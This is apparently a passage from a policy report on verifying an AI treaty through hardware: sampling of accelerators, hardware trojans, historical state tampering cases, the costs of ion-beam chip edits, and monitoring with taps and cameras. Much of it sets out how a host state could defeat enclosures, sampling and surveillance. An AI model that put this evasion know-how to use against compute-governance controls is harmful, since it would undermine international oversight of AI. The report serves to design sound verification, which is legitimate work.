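If examining a chip ruins it, inspectors can examine only a sample. *Research Directions for Verifiable Crypto-Physically Secure TEEs* recommends a "cut-and-choose" procedure, which resembles the random selection proposed for nuclear monitoring equipment, except that the examination destroys the chosen chips. The host state must not know the selection in advance or be able to swap the remaining chips afterwards.

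According to *Hardware Trojan Detection Using Unsupervised Deep Learning* (2022), a foundry could pay for a second set of masks and put a trojan into only part of a batch, which would probably escape standard tests. The table applies the sampling calculation from the start of this report to 10,000 accelerators worth $30,000 each.

| Altered chips | Chance of recognising an altered chip | Chance of discovery if inspectors destroy 294 | Number to destroy for a 95% chance | Value of those chips |
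|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 100% | 95% | 294 | $9 million |
| 100 | 50% | 77% | about 590 | $18 million |
| 10 | 100% | 26% | about 2,590 | $78 million |
| 10 | 50% | 14% | about 5,180 | $155 million |

The 2023 study achieved a 50% recognition rate for replaced cells at 28 nm. At that rate, inspectors looking for ten altered accelerators would have to destroy more than half of the cluster.

Destroying 294 accelerators might be affordable, since they are only 3% of the total. Examining them is the bigger problem, because even at four months each, the work would take almost a century with one microscope. Baker and colleagues suggest speeding this up by working in parallel. In the extreme case, a laboratory would take one copy of a chip for each of the chip's layers, up to about 100, and strip each copy down to a different layer.

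Examining one random layer of each sampled chip would work well for a trojan present in every chip, but badly for one that a foundry put into only a few. If 100 accelerators are altered, inspectors who sample 294 and examine every layer have a 95% chance of finding one. If the alteration is visible in only one of 100 layers, examining one random layer per chip reduces that chance to about 3%.

Baker and colleagues also propose scanning only the most important parts, such as the security module that holds the keys. If this block took up 1 mm², the scanning work would shrink by a factor of 800, and inspectors could realistically sample several hundred chips. They would still have to confirm that the rest of the accelerator depends on the block, because it could be a decoy that passes inspection while other circuits perform its function.

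These figures hold only if inspectors have some chance of recognising an altered chip. If the foundry swapped two cells that look identical under the microscope, inspectors would not find the swap even by destroying all 10,000 accelerators.

Tracking chips from the start would leave fewer opportunities for substitution. In *How to Catch a GPU*, Koopmanschap and Barten (2026) describe following every new accelerator from the foundry through testing and packaging to installation. They consider this feasible because only a handful of companies make the essential parts. But the host state itself would declare most existing accelerators under the treaty, after years without monitoring.

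### A design to compare against

Puschner and colleagues could recognise a change because they had the original design files. Inspectors without a trusted reference could compare accelerators with one another, which would expose one that differed from the rest but not an alteration that all of them shared.

Baker and colleagues describe a full check for an inspector who does not trust the chip's designer. The inspector must confirm that the layout seen under the microscope matches the one the designer disclosed, that this layout corresponds to the circuit the designer claims it represents, and that the circuit contains no back door. The semiconductor industry already has methods for the first two tasks, because companies take rivals' chips apart in patent disputes. The search for back doors is open-ended, since nobody can list in advance every way to hide one.

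The company that owns the design has good reason to refuse to disclose it, because an accelerator's layout is among its most valuable secrets and the inspectors would work for a rival state. Baker and colleagues note that thieves have reportedly already taken much of the leading AI chip designs, so disclosure might do less harm than it seems. They also mention technology that would let inspectors check a design without seeing all of it. This technology has to run on hardware the inspecting party already trusts, so it cannot be the first step.

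A state that imports its accelerators may also fear that they contain functions it never asked for, such as a way for the exporter to locate or disable them. In 2025, Chinese regulators questioned Nvidia about possible back doors in the H20, an accelerator made for the Chinese market, and Nvidia denied that there were any. Outsiders cannot easily check such a denial, for the same reasons that an inspecting party cannot easily check a host state's chips.

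A treaty would add to this fear, because the accelerators it covered would be designed to report to foreigners and might switch themselves off if an authorisation ran out. If American inspectors were monitoring Nvidia chips in a Chinese data centre, they might obtain the reference design from Nvidia, but Chinese engineers would need the same files to confirm that the chips did only what the treaty allowed. If the chips were designed and made in China, the Americans would have to ask for the files. In both cases, swapping two cells could hide a back door from either side.

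Inspectors can depend less on any single manufacturer by repeating a calculation on devices from several suppliers and comparing the answers. Baker and colleagues suggest this for the inspecting party's own equipment, where a back door would produce a mismatch unless the suppliers had coordinated. The comparison works there because the inspectors choose the calculation and see every result. The host state's accelerators, however, could return correct answers to every test and still do undeclared work between tests.

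## What states are known to have done to protected hardware

Governments have opened, altered and studied one another's equipment for decades, mostly in secret. The public evidence comes from a few declassified histories, leaks, audits and press reports, some much more reliable than others.

| Case | Type of evidence | What it establishes |
|---|---|---|
| Soviet implants in American typewriters, about 1976–84 | Declassified history | The implants worked; the losses are unknown |
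| US interception of network equipment in transit | Leaked agency document | The method, and one success by the agency's own account |
| CIA-sponsored research on Apple chips and PC security chips, 2010–12 | Leaked conference abstracts | Aims and methods, but few results |
| American surveillance plane in Chinese hands, 2001 | Leaked damage assessment and censored official report | What China could examine, not what it learned |
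| US protection of weapons technology | Official audits | Management problems, but no attack results |
| Spy chips on Supermicro server boards | Press allegation, denied | Nothing confirmed |

### Sixteen typewriters

The best-documented case comes from GUNMAN, an operation by the US National Security Agency (NSA). *Learning from the Enemy* (Maneki 2012) is the agency's published account. In 1983, a friendly government warned the United States that it had found a Soviet bug in equipment at its own embassy. The next year, the NSA replaced electronic equipment throughout the American embassy in Moscow and shipped about 11 tons of old machines home. In July 1984, a technician x-raying an IBM typewriter noticed circuits inside a metal bar that ran the length of the machine.

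Six of the 44 typewriters sent home contained implants. Later searches found seven more in Moscow and three in the Leningrad consulate. These typewriters print by turning a ball to the right character. Soviet engineers had fitted magnets to the parts that steer the ball. Sensors in the bar could then detect the ball's movements, and a transmitter could send the text out by radio.

The implants transmitted in short bursts in the same band as local television, and the Soviets could switch them off remotely when inspectors came. NSA engineers estimated that a skilled technician could install one in half an hour.

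The implants went unnoticed for about eight years, even though an American technician examined typewriters in 1978. The technician expected any bug to draw on the typewriter's power supply and so x-rayed only the motor and a few electrical parts, but the implants of that period ran on batteries. If inspectors had chosen ten of the 44 typewriters at random and x-rayed them completely, the sample would have had an 81% chance of including at least one with an implant. The 1978 inspection failed because the technician x-rayed the wrong parts, and examining more typewriters in the same way would not have helped.

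The typewriters were ordinary office machines without tamper protection, so GUNMAN is evidence that the Soviets were skilled at concealing implants, but not that they could defeat protective enclosures. Maneki reports that Soviet intelligence most likely installed the implants while customs officials had the machines. The FBI could not establish who had used the typewriters or where, partly because the State Department destroyed its records every two years. A treaty would need records of each accelerator's location and repairs to be kept for longer.

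The NSA used several kinds of tamper evidence for the replacement equipment. Its staff took every item apart and x-rayed it before shipment, as a reference for later inspections. They sealed the equipment in plastic bags that they believed the Soviet Union could not copy, put microscopic marks on the staples of the outer wrapping, and installed light sensors in the trailers. As far as the NSA knows, nobody interfered with the shipment. The Soviets also banned their own staff, as a precaution, from typing classified documents on electric typewriters.

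Even good packaging worked only if people used it properly. In 1984, an NSA chemist visited a Navy ship and met the custodian of its encryption keys. He had taken all the keys out of their tamper-proof canister at once, and he told her that the plastic bags the canister came in were great for storing fish bait.

### Interception and stolen keys

American agencies have also altered equipment on its way to the user. A leaked NSA document from June 2010, which the journalist Glenn Greenwald published in 2014, describes staff diverting shipments of servers and routers to a secret location, installing implants, then repackaging the equipment and sending it on to the buyers. In one case, an implant contacted the NSA several months later and gave the agency access to the network. The document does not report how often the method failed or whether any buyer noticed.

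An agency can also steal keys from the manufacturer. The Intercept (2015) reports that the NSA and its British counterpart, GCHQ, broke into the networks of Gemalto, the largest maker of SIM cards, and stole large quantities of the keys that protect mobile calls. Gemalto accepted that the agencies had probably attacked it, but said they had reached only its office networks and could not have taken keys on a massive scale.

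These cases suggest that intelligence services prefer to attack the supply chain when they can reach it, because opening finished chips one by one is much more work. For a treaty, the equivalent target would be the factory that puts the attestation keys into accelerators. If the factory kept copies of the private keys, a host state with an agent there could steal them instead of using an ion beam to extract them from the chips.

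The best-known allegation of a supply-chain attack on server hardware remains unconfirmed. In October 2018, Bloomberg Businessweek reported that Chinese agents had hidden tiny chips on boards made for Supermicro, an American server company, and that the boards had reached almost 30 companies, including Apple and Amazon. Supermicro, Apple and Amazon all denied the story. The US Department of Homeland Security and Britain's National Cyber Security Centre said they had no reason to doubt the denials by Apple and Amazon. Supermicro later said outside investigators had found no malicious hardware. Bloomberg stood by its reporting and published a further story in 2021.

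Nobody has publicly produced one of the altered boards. GUNMAN makes such an attack believable, but it is not evidence that this one happened. Treaty inspectors who accused a host state without a physical specimen would probably face a similar dispute.

### Key extraction at the "Jamboree"

The Intercept reported that from 2006 the CIA sponsored a secret annual conference, the Trusted Computing Base Jamboree, on defeating the security of commercial electronics. The report drew on documents leaked by Edward Snowden, a former NSA contractor.

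Two talks in 2011 were about a key in Apple's A4 processor, used in the iPhone 4 and the first iPad. Every A4 held the same key, which decrypted the device's startup software, so a key extracted from one chip would have worked for all of them. One talk covered measuring the chip's power use and electromagnetic emissions, and the other covered taking the chip apart. According to the abstracts, the researchers wanted the key because American intelligence depended on a small number of software flaws, which Apple kept fixing. A treaty chip with well-reviewed software could give a host state the same reason to invest in physical attacks.

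The leaked documents do not show that either approach worked. The abstract *Secure Key Extraction by Physical De-Processing of Apple's A4 Processor*, published by The Intercept in 2015, describes the benefits of extracting the key "if successful". The researchers were still comparing the A4 with known Samsung chips to find out what type of memory held the key and where. Jonathan Zdziarski, an iPhone forensics specialist, describes the work as speculative and unfinished, and says the key could not have unlocked individual users' data.

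The evidence of success is stronger for the trusted platform module (TPM), a security chip that stores a computer's encryption keys. The Intercept reported that researchers at the 2010 conference boasted they could extract the keys used by BitLocker, Microsoft's disk encryption. In *Can the NSA Break Microsoft's BitLocker?*, Schneier (2015) considers the source document much less definitive. That document is an abstract, published by The Intercept as *TPM Vulnerabilities to Power Analysis and An Exposed Exploit to Bitlocker* (2015). In it, the presenters describe using publicly known attacks on TPMs from five manufacturers and promise results for extracting a key from the chip's emissions while it remains on the motherboard. The presenters claim success in a laboratory, but the abstract is not evidence that an agency used the attack on a real target.

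According to a leaked US budget, a related programme, the Analysis of Target Systems Project, had more than 200 people and $35 million in 2012. It aimed to develop new capabilities against 50 commercial security products by the end of 2013. If funding stayed the same, that would be about $700,000 per product. The programme covered software and network protocols as well as devices, so this figure is not an estimate of what it costs to break a chip.

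### A surveillance plane on Hainan

On 1 April 2001, a Chinese fighter collided with an American EP-3E surveillance plane over the South China Sea, and the American crew made an emergency landing on the Chinese island of Hainan. The Navy later released a partly censored investigation. CBS News' *China 'Likely' Saw U.S. Secrets* reports that it did not assess the damage but called the compromise of classified material "highly probable". A much more detailed U.S. Navy and NSA assessment from July 2001 became public only through Snowden's leak.

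The plane landed with 16 encryption devices on board. Their designers had assumed an enemy would eventually obtain them, so they made the secrecy of messages depend on keys that users normally changed every day. The crew used a built-in function to erase the keys from all 16 devices, and the assessment rated the damage to American encryption as low. Controllers replaced most of the other exposed keys within 15 hours. One GPS key had 250,000 users, and replacing it took until 12 April.

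An inspecting party could likewise limit the damage from a stolen attestation key by preparing replacement keys in advance, but it would first have to know about the theft. The United States knew immediately that it had lost the plane, whereas a host state would try to copy a key without anyone noticing.

The plane's intelligence-gathering equipment had no comparable protection, so the crew tried to destroy it by hand. According to The Intercept's *Snowden Documents Reveal Scope of Secrets Exposed to China* (2017), they had about 40 minutes between the collision and the landing, though one crew member said only about 20 remained when the destruction began. Only one of the 24 crew members had taken part in an in-flight destruction drill, and eight had no training for it.

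The plane had no shredder, only a dull fire axe. The crew smashed screens and controls, but the more important tuners and signal processors survived. They also hit three laptops with the axe but probably destroyed only one hard drive. They tore up paper keys by hand, and American experts later showed that they could reconstruct keys torn that way. Investigators concluded that the crew had had enough time to throw everything sensitive out of the plane.

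The Navy still prepares to destroy classified material in an emergency. Navy Reserve Forces Command's *Emergency Action Plan for Classified Material and Communications Security Material* (2024) includes a destruction plan and a record of exercises.

The failure of 24 people to destroy the sensitive equipment on one aircraft strengthens the case for enclosures that disable accelerators automatically.

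China returned the plane in pieces, and American specialists inspected about 300 items for tampering. Some signs were obvious, such as a component that Chinese technicians had mounted upside down and others they had left without screws. Traces of the work on some circuit boards and chips were visible only under a microscope. The specialists found no implants but acknowledged that they might have missed one.

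This is a rare public example of one state's experts examining hardware that another state had opened, as treaty inspectors would have to. But China had little reason to hide that it had opened the equipment, so the visible traces do not show how well its laboratories could conceal tampering.

### Protecting American weapons

The US Defense Department has to protect its own technology, because other countries want to study the weapons it loses. Huber and Scott's *The Role and Nature of Anti-Tamper Techniques in U.S. Defense Acquisition* explains that technology can escape through sale to an ally, accidental loss, or capture in a war. In 1999, the department adopted a policy of building "anti-tamper" protection into critical technologies.

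The Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal programmes for Congress, found that the Department of Defense struggled to implement anti-tamper protection. According to GAO's *Defense Acquisitions* (2004), programme managers had to decide which technologies were critical, and different people could reach different conclusions. Managers treated protection as an extra requirement that added cost, and some programmes fell behind schedule. Protection was particularly difficult to add once a weapon was already in design or production. One programme settled for less secure alternatives.

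GAO's *Defense Acquisitions* (2008) reports that the Defense Department had set up training and sponsored research but still had no department-wide direction. Intelligence assessments of the threat were inconsistent, and managers lacked models for estimating risks and costs. Government Executive's *Defense urged to take steps to prevent systems tampering* (2008) notes that one programme could protect a technology that another left unprotected. An adversary could then study the unprotected version.

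The department's 2015 directive on anti-tamper defines its purpose as preventing or delaying exploitation, so officials do not assume that protection will last forever. The audits examined management and did not test whether any protection worked. But they show that even a government that wanted the protection had trouble adding it late, so fitting enclosures to accelerators already in service may also be difficult.

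Nuclear weapons have stronger protection, but outsiders know even less about how well it works. The Defense Department's *Nuclear Matters Handbook* describes coded locks that prevent unauthorised use, and a system that automatically damages critical components if it senses someone trying to reach them. This is an official precedent for a tamper-responsive device that destroys what it protects, but the handbook gives no figures for response time, false alarms or resistance to attack.

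### Missing attempts and missing results

These sources can't be used to calculate a state's success rate because none includes a full list of attempts and their outcomes. The GUNMAN record includes 16 successful installations but no count of failed ones. The Jamboree abstracts describe attempts whose outcomes are mostly unknown. The NSA document on interception mentions a success but does not give the number of shipments the agency altered.

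The known cases are also an unrepresentative sample. An ally's warning led to the discovery of the typewriter implants, and a single leaker provided both the Jamboree documents and the detailed EP-3 assessment. Attackers may keep their failures secret out of embarrassment, and may keep their best successes secret because the methods still work.

Much of the evidence on attacks concerns the United States, because its documents leaked. This does not mean that Chinese or Russian laboratories attempt or achieve less. The leaked research is more than a decade old and covers chips much simpler than today's accelerators.

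## Cost estimates and expert judgements for AI chips

No state laboratory has yet attacked an enclosed accelerator in a public test, so treaty designers have to rely on expert judgements, which seem to conflict. Petrie and Aarne think that states can probably defeat the best enclosures now available. But Scher and Thiergart's 2024 MIRI survey, *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, gives tamper-evident chips its highest feasibility rating.

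### What the ratings measure

| Source | Mechanism | Adversary | Judgement | Timescale |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Petrie and Aarne | Best existing enclosures | State | State can probably defeat them; cost per device hard to estimate | – |
| Petrie and Aarne | Tamper-evident enclosure added to existing accelerators | State that wants to stay hidden | "Best-effort" solution possible | 1–3 years |
| Scher and Thiergart | Tamper-evident chips, including cameras and seals | Well-resourced state | High feasibility | 1–5 years |
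| Scher and Thiergart | Tamper-proof chips | Well-resourced state | Medium feasibility | 1–5 years |
| Scher and Thiergart | flexHEG | Well-resourced state | Medium feasibility | 2–5 years |
| Ansari | flexHEG and on-chip off-switches | Companies, non-state groups and states | Plausible, but no working prototype | 1.5–4 years to develop, 4 more to deploy |
| Harack, Trager and colleagues | Several tools combined | States | Each tool imperfect, but the combination could work | A few years |
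| Baker and colleagues | Tamper-proof server enclosures | States | Open engineering challenge | – |
| Koopmanschap and Barten | Monitored facilities, with shutdown as a last resort | States | Technically sufficient | – |

The definitions of the ratings resolve much of the conflict. Scher and Thiergart rate a mechanism "high" if they know of no major technical obstacle to building it, and "medium" if fewer than 200 experts could probably supply the missing innovation within a year. Neither rating is a prediction of how long the mechanism would withstand attack by a state's laboratory. Their tamper-evident category also includes video cameras, which are much easier to supply than an enclosure that detects a 0.3 mm hole.

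Scher and Thiergart assume political will comparable to the American response to the attacks of 11 September 2001. They call their assumptions very optimistic and have low confidence in most of the estimates.

The goals also differ. Koopmanschap and Barten rate a whole facility that has inspectors, cameras and power measurements, so their conclusion could hold even if the enclosure is weak. Baker and colleagues list the enclosure as a separate engineering task that remains unfinished.

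The timescales differ mainly because some designs require new chips. Petrie and Aarne estimate that accelerators with built-in flexHEG hardware would displace older ones in frontier AI development 3.7 to 7.9 years after the manufacturer starts work. Ansari's two stages add up to 5.5 to 8 years. An enclosure that fits existing accelerators avoids most of that wait.

These experts also draw on one another's work, so their agreement is weaker evidence than it looks. Ansari takes the development times from the CNAS report that Aarne co-wrote. Scher and Thiergart thank Petrie, Baker, Harack and TamperSec's Jonathan Happel for discussion or feedback, and cite TamperSec's website as previous work on both kinds of protected chip.

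Petrie and Aarne estimate that adapting existing tamper-evidence methods to accelerators would take 2 to 10 person-years, or more if the team tried to advance the field. Yet they expect a state attacker to employ hundreds of people. They want outsiders to test the finished design by attacking it. They also suggest that governments with classified knowledge may be better placed to judge whether any enclosure could stop a state that attacks openly.

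### The price of editing 10,000 accelerators

The main dispute over cost is about editing an accelerator's circuits with a focused ion beam. Ansari calls it economically implausible to edit thousands of chips one by one, even for a highly capable state. Happel thinks an edit would probably cost less than $1,000. In an online discussion, he cited rental rates of $100 to $350 an hour for the machine, less than an hour for one edit, and about a day of other preparation.

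At $1,000 each, editing 10,000 accelerators would cost $10 million, which is little for a state. But Happel's $1,000 figure is rough. He mentioned that the University of Washington charges $165 an hour for its staff to do the work. Eight hours of preparation at that rate would cost $1,320, so staying under $1,000 would require cheaper labour or preparing several chips together.

Happel took the preparation time from IOActive's attack on the RP2350, a much simpler chip. That attack read stored data and destroyed the chip, but an edited accelerator has to keep working. Happel replied that both jobs use the same machine, which supports his hourly rate but not his preparation time. He was also mentoring a project to calculate more accurate costs for specific attacks, so the $1,000 is best treated as a first estimate.

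A fuller calculation has to include the accelerators that the attacker ruins. Let *N* be the number of accelerators edited, *y* the share that still work afterwards, *c* the cost of each edit, *p* the price of an accelerator and *F* the cost of developing the attack. The cost per working, altered accelerator is then

(*F* + *N*(*c* + (1 − *y*)*p*)) / (*yN*).

The table assumes that a state edits all 10,000 accelerators in this report's running example and that each is worth $30,000. It also assumes a development cost of $100 million, which would pay 150 specialists $200,000 a year for two years and leave $40 million for instruments and practice chips. Happel's rental rate includes part of the cost of the instruments, so the table slightly overstates the total.

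| Share still working | Cost of each edit | Total cost | Cost per working, altered accelerator |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | $1,000 | $140 million | $15,600 |
| 90% | $10,000 | $230 million | $25,600 |
| 50% | $1,000 | $260 million | $52,000 |
| 50% | $10,000 | $350 million | $70,000 |
| 10% | $1,000 | $380 million | $380,000 |

The survival rate affects the cost most. Starting from the first row, making each edit ten times as expensive adds $10,000 per working accelerator, while lowering the survival rate from 90% to 50% adds more than $36,000. Even the worst case costs less than $400 million, so Ansari's argument is weak if it rests on money alone.

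The argument is stronger if a useful change requires many edits. Suppose each edit leaves the chip working 99% of the time. Ten edits would leave about 90% of chips working, 70 about half, and 230 about a tenth. At an hour per edit and $350 an hour, the machine time for 70 edits would cost $24,500, almost as much as a new accelerator. Happel's estimate covers one edit, but Petrie's scattered security blocks would force an attacker to make thousands.

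Tampering also has to be cheaper than the alternatives. Aarne and Petrie list several, including secretly manufacturing chips without governance hardware and stockpiling older ones. If edits cost $1,000 each, altering an accelerator costs less than buying a new one only if at least 68% of the altered accelerators survive. A state that could acquire undeclared chips unnoticed might therefore have no reason to alter chips with an ion beam. Koopmanschap and Barten use Epoch AI's count of 20.2 million frontier AI chips worldwide and conclude that hundreds of thousands to millions have no known owner.

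The need for secrecy limits a host state more than money does, because the state has to explain every declared accelerator it ruins. If 5% of 10,000 accelerators normally fail each year, inspectors should expect about 500 failures. Any number from roughly 460 to 540 would look ordinary, so the state could hide about 40 extra losses. If half of the edited chips survived, it could successfully alter 40 accelerators a year. At 90% survival it could alter 360, and at 99% almost 4,000. It could hide more losses if it had exaggerated its failure rate from the start, so inspectors would need independent failure data.

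### When one success works everywhere

A state pays for a reusable break only once, so the cost per accelerator falls as the fleet grows. If the same $100 million produced a key or a firmware flaw that worked on every accelerator, the cost would be $10,000 per accelerator for a fleet of 10,000 and $1,000 for a fleet of 100,000, and the state would ruin only its practice chips. By contrast, with edits at $1,000 each and 50% survival, the same increase in fleet size would reduce the cost per working accelerator only from $52,000 to $34,000.

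If each accelerator has its own key, a state using a destructive method such as IOActive's loses one accelerator for each key it extracts. It then needs another accelerator to do the forbidden work, and probably a convincing decoy to put in the empty slot.

Treaty designers can gain more by eliminating secrets shared between chips than by making each edit more expensive. If every chip has a unique key, an attacker must attack thousands of chips separately instead of running a single $100 million project, and each attempt could ruin the chip or attract attention.

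### Deterring a state that wants to stay hidden

In a passage headed "How Secure is Secure Enough?", Petrie and Aarne set a standard for flexHEG: for most actors in most circumstances, cheating should cost more than it gains. They would combine enclosures and cryptography with intelligence work, random inspections and rewards for whistleblowers.

Their historical example, that impromptu inspections under the Biological Weapons Convention raised the cost of secret violations, is unconvincing. The convention has no inspection system of its own, and the Soviet Union ran a large secret weapons programme after joining it.

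Naci Cankaya's working paper, *A system overview for near term low trust AI compute verification*, puts the argument more precisely for a state that wants to stay hidden, drawing on work by the cryptographers Aumann and Lindell. If *P* is the probability of detection, *L* the cost of being caught and *G* the expected gain, cheating does not pay when

*P* × *L* > *G*.

The left side can also include the attack's cost, *C*. Suppose a state expects to gain $10 billion and would lose $50 billion if caught. If the attack cost nothing, a detection probability above 20% would deter the state. If it cost $260 million, as in the table's middle row, the threshold would fall only to 19.5%, and doubling that cost would lower it to 19%. With stakes this high, the enclosure deters cheating mainly by making it easier to detect.

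A larger attack is easier to detect partly because more people know about it. If each of the 150 specialists had a 0.1% chance per year of exposing the project through a leak, a defection or a mistake, the chance of exposure over two years would be 26%, enough to deter the state in this example. At 0.01% per person per year, it would be 3%. Nobody knows the true figure for a secret semiconductor laboratory, and it probably varies greatly between countries.

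A cheating state can also improve its chances by practising. Cankaya acknowledges that attackers could build copies of the verification system and use only attacks that worked reliably on them. But he argues that they would still have to get past every layer at once, every time. Multiple layers add protection if they fail independently, but less if the same technician can reach them all.

Detection must also lead to an accusation that other states believe. Cankaya notes that a failed check could come from a random memory error or faulty software as well as from cheating. If inspectors noticed 50% of attacks but could prove intent in only one in five of those, the state would face a 10% chance of punishment, well below the threshold in the example. Cankaya wants the parties to agree in advance on a series of increasingly intrusive investigations that would end in a finding of either error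 or malice.

Deterrence also requires a credible penalty. Aarne and Petrie assume that retaliation can deter any attack that inspectors can detect. That assumption is least safe when a treaty is under severe strain, because a state that expects a decisive military advantage, or already plans to leave, may accept the penalty. Petrie and Aarne imagine that a state openly breaking its commitments could assign thousands of experts to disabling the protection. Only an enclosure that destroyed the accelerator in time would stop them.

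### Designs that ask less of the enclosure

Other designs make the chips harder to reach or make their internal secrets less important. *Nuclear Arms Control Verification and Lessons for AI Treaties* (2023) proposes inspecting random samples of chips at data centres and storage sites, starting soon after production. Cameras would monitor the chips at these sites and in transit. Inspectors would arrive at short notice and could interview staff and collect tips.

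Scher and Thiergart suggest monitoring the perimeter continuously and sending all equipment through entrances that both sides watch, an approach for which the START nuclear arms treaties provide a precedent. They think ordinary fences and cameras would probably suffice if both sides could monitor them, and they rate the approach as highly feasible in under two years. Inspectors could also install cameras inside the data centre to look for chips being swapped, removed or altered.

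They also propose limiting how fast groups of accelerators can communicate. For example, 128 accelerators could have fast connections to one another but very slow connections to the outside. The slow connections would be enough to send text answers to users, but not to exchange the much larger updates needed to train a model jointly with other groups. Inspectors could check the cables without seeing the developer's code. The limit would not depend on a key inside the accelerator, but it would depend on nobody adding another cable.

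Cankaya's system goes further and does not require the accelerator to report anything truthfully. Network taps, the traffic-fingerprinting devices described earlier, send the inspecting party only hashes of the traffic. Inspectors pick some hashes at random, and the host must supply the matching data to an isolated computer system inside the data centre. That system reruns the computation and releases only the result that both sides agreed to disclose.

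Neither side trusts the other's processors, even after inspecting them, so each uses its own and compares the results. The host can also recalculate the hashes to confirm that the taps are not leaking its data. Stealing an accelerator's attestation key would not help a cheater, because the system does not use the key. The cheater would instead have to find a hidden connection around the taps or make them produce false hashes that would pass a later audit.

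Seals and PUFs can still help, but they are never the only defence. Cankaya thinks full protection against a highly capable adversary "is unlikely to be solved in the near future (if ever)". He therefore wants continuous monitoring of the people who enter, the devices they touch, the taps' cables, the perimeter, and any suspicious radio signals or sounds. Vetted guards from diverse backgrounds could do some of this monitoring. The design is still a working draft. He aims for it to cost less than 10% as much as the hardware it monitors, ideally less than 1%, and to be deployed within weeks or months.

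### Who guards the guarded site

The obvious objection is that the host state runs the site. It employs the technicians, supplies the power, controls the roads and can delay visitors on safety grounds. Cankaya's threat model makes the problem harder because it assumes that the government and all its companies cooperate in cheating. Guards and cameras that answered to the host would add little assurance beyond the host's promise to comply.

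The inspecting party could install its own cameras and sensors and station its own people at the entrances, which would help most against slow attacks. Editing a chip with an ion beam means taking the accelerator to a laboratory for at least a day, and inspectors would have a good chance of noticing its removal on camera or at the entrance. A technician could fit a memory interposer in minutes during an ordinary repair. To catch that, someone would have to watch the repair closely and know what should be inside the server.

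A host could also interrupt the monitoring. A camera that loses power leaves a gap in the record, but power cuts also happen by accident. Inspectors would therefore have to recheck any equipment that someone could have reached during the gap. They would again depend on seals, enclosures and microscopes, at least until they had examined or replaced that equipment.

Shutting down the whole facility would still depend on the host. Koopmanschap and Barten consider complete shutdown reliable because the operator can cut power to every chip in a facility from a single point. Under a treaty, that operator would answer to the host state. Inspectors could confirm that the power was off, but only for as long as the host let them stay.
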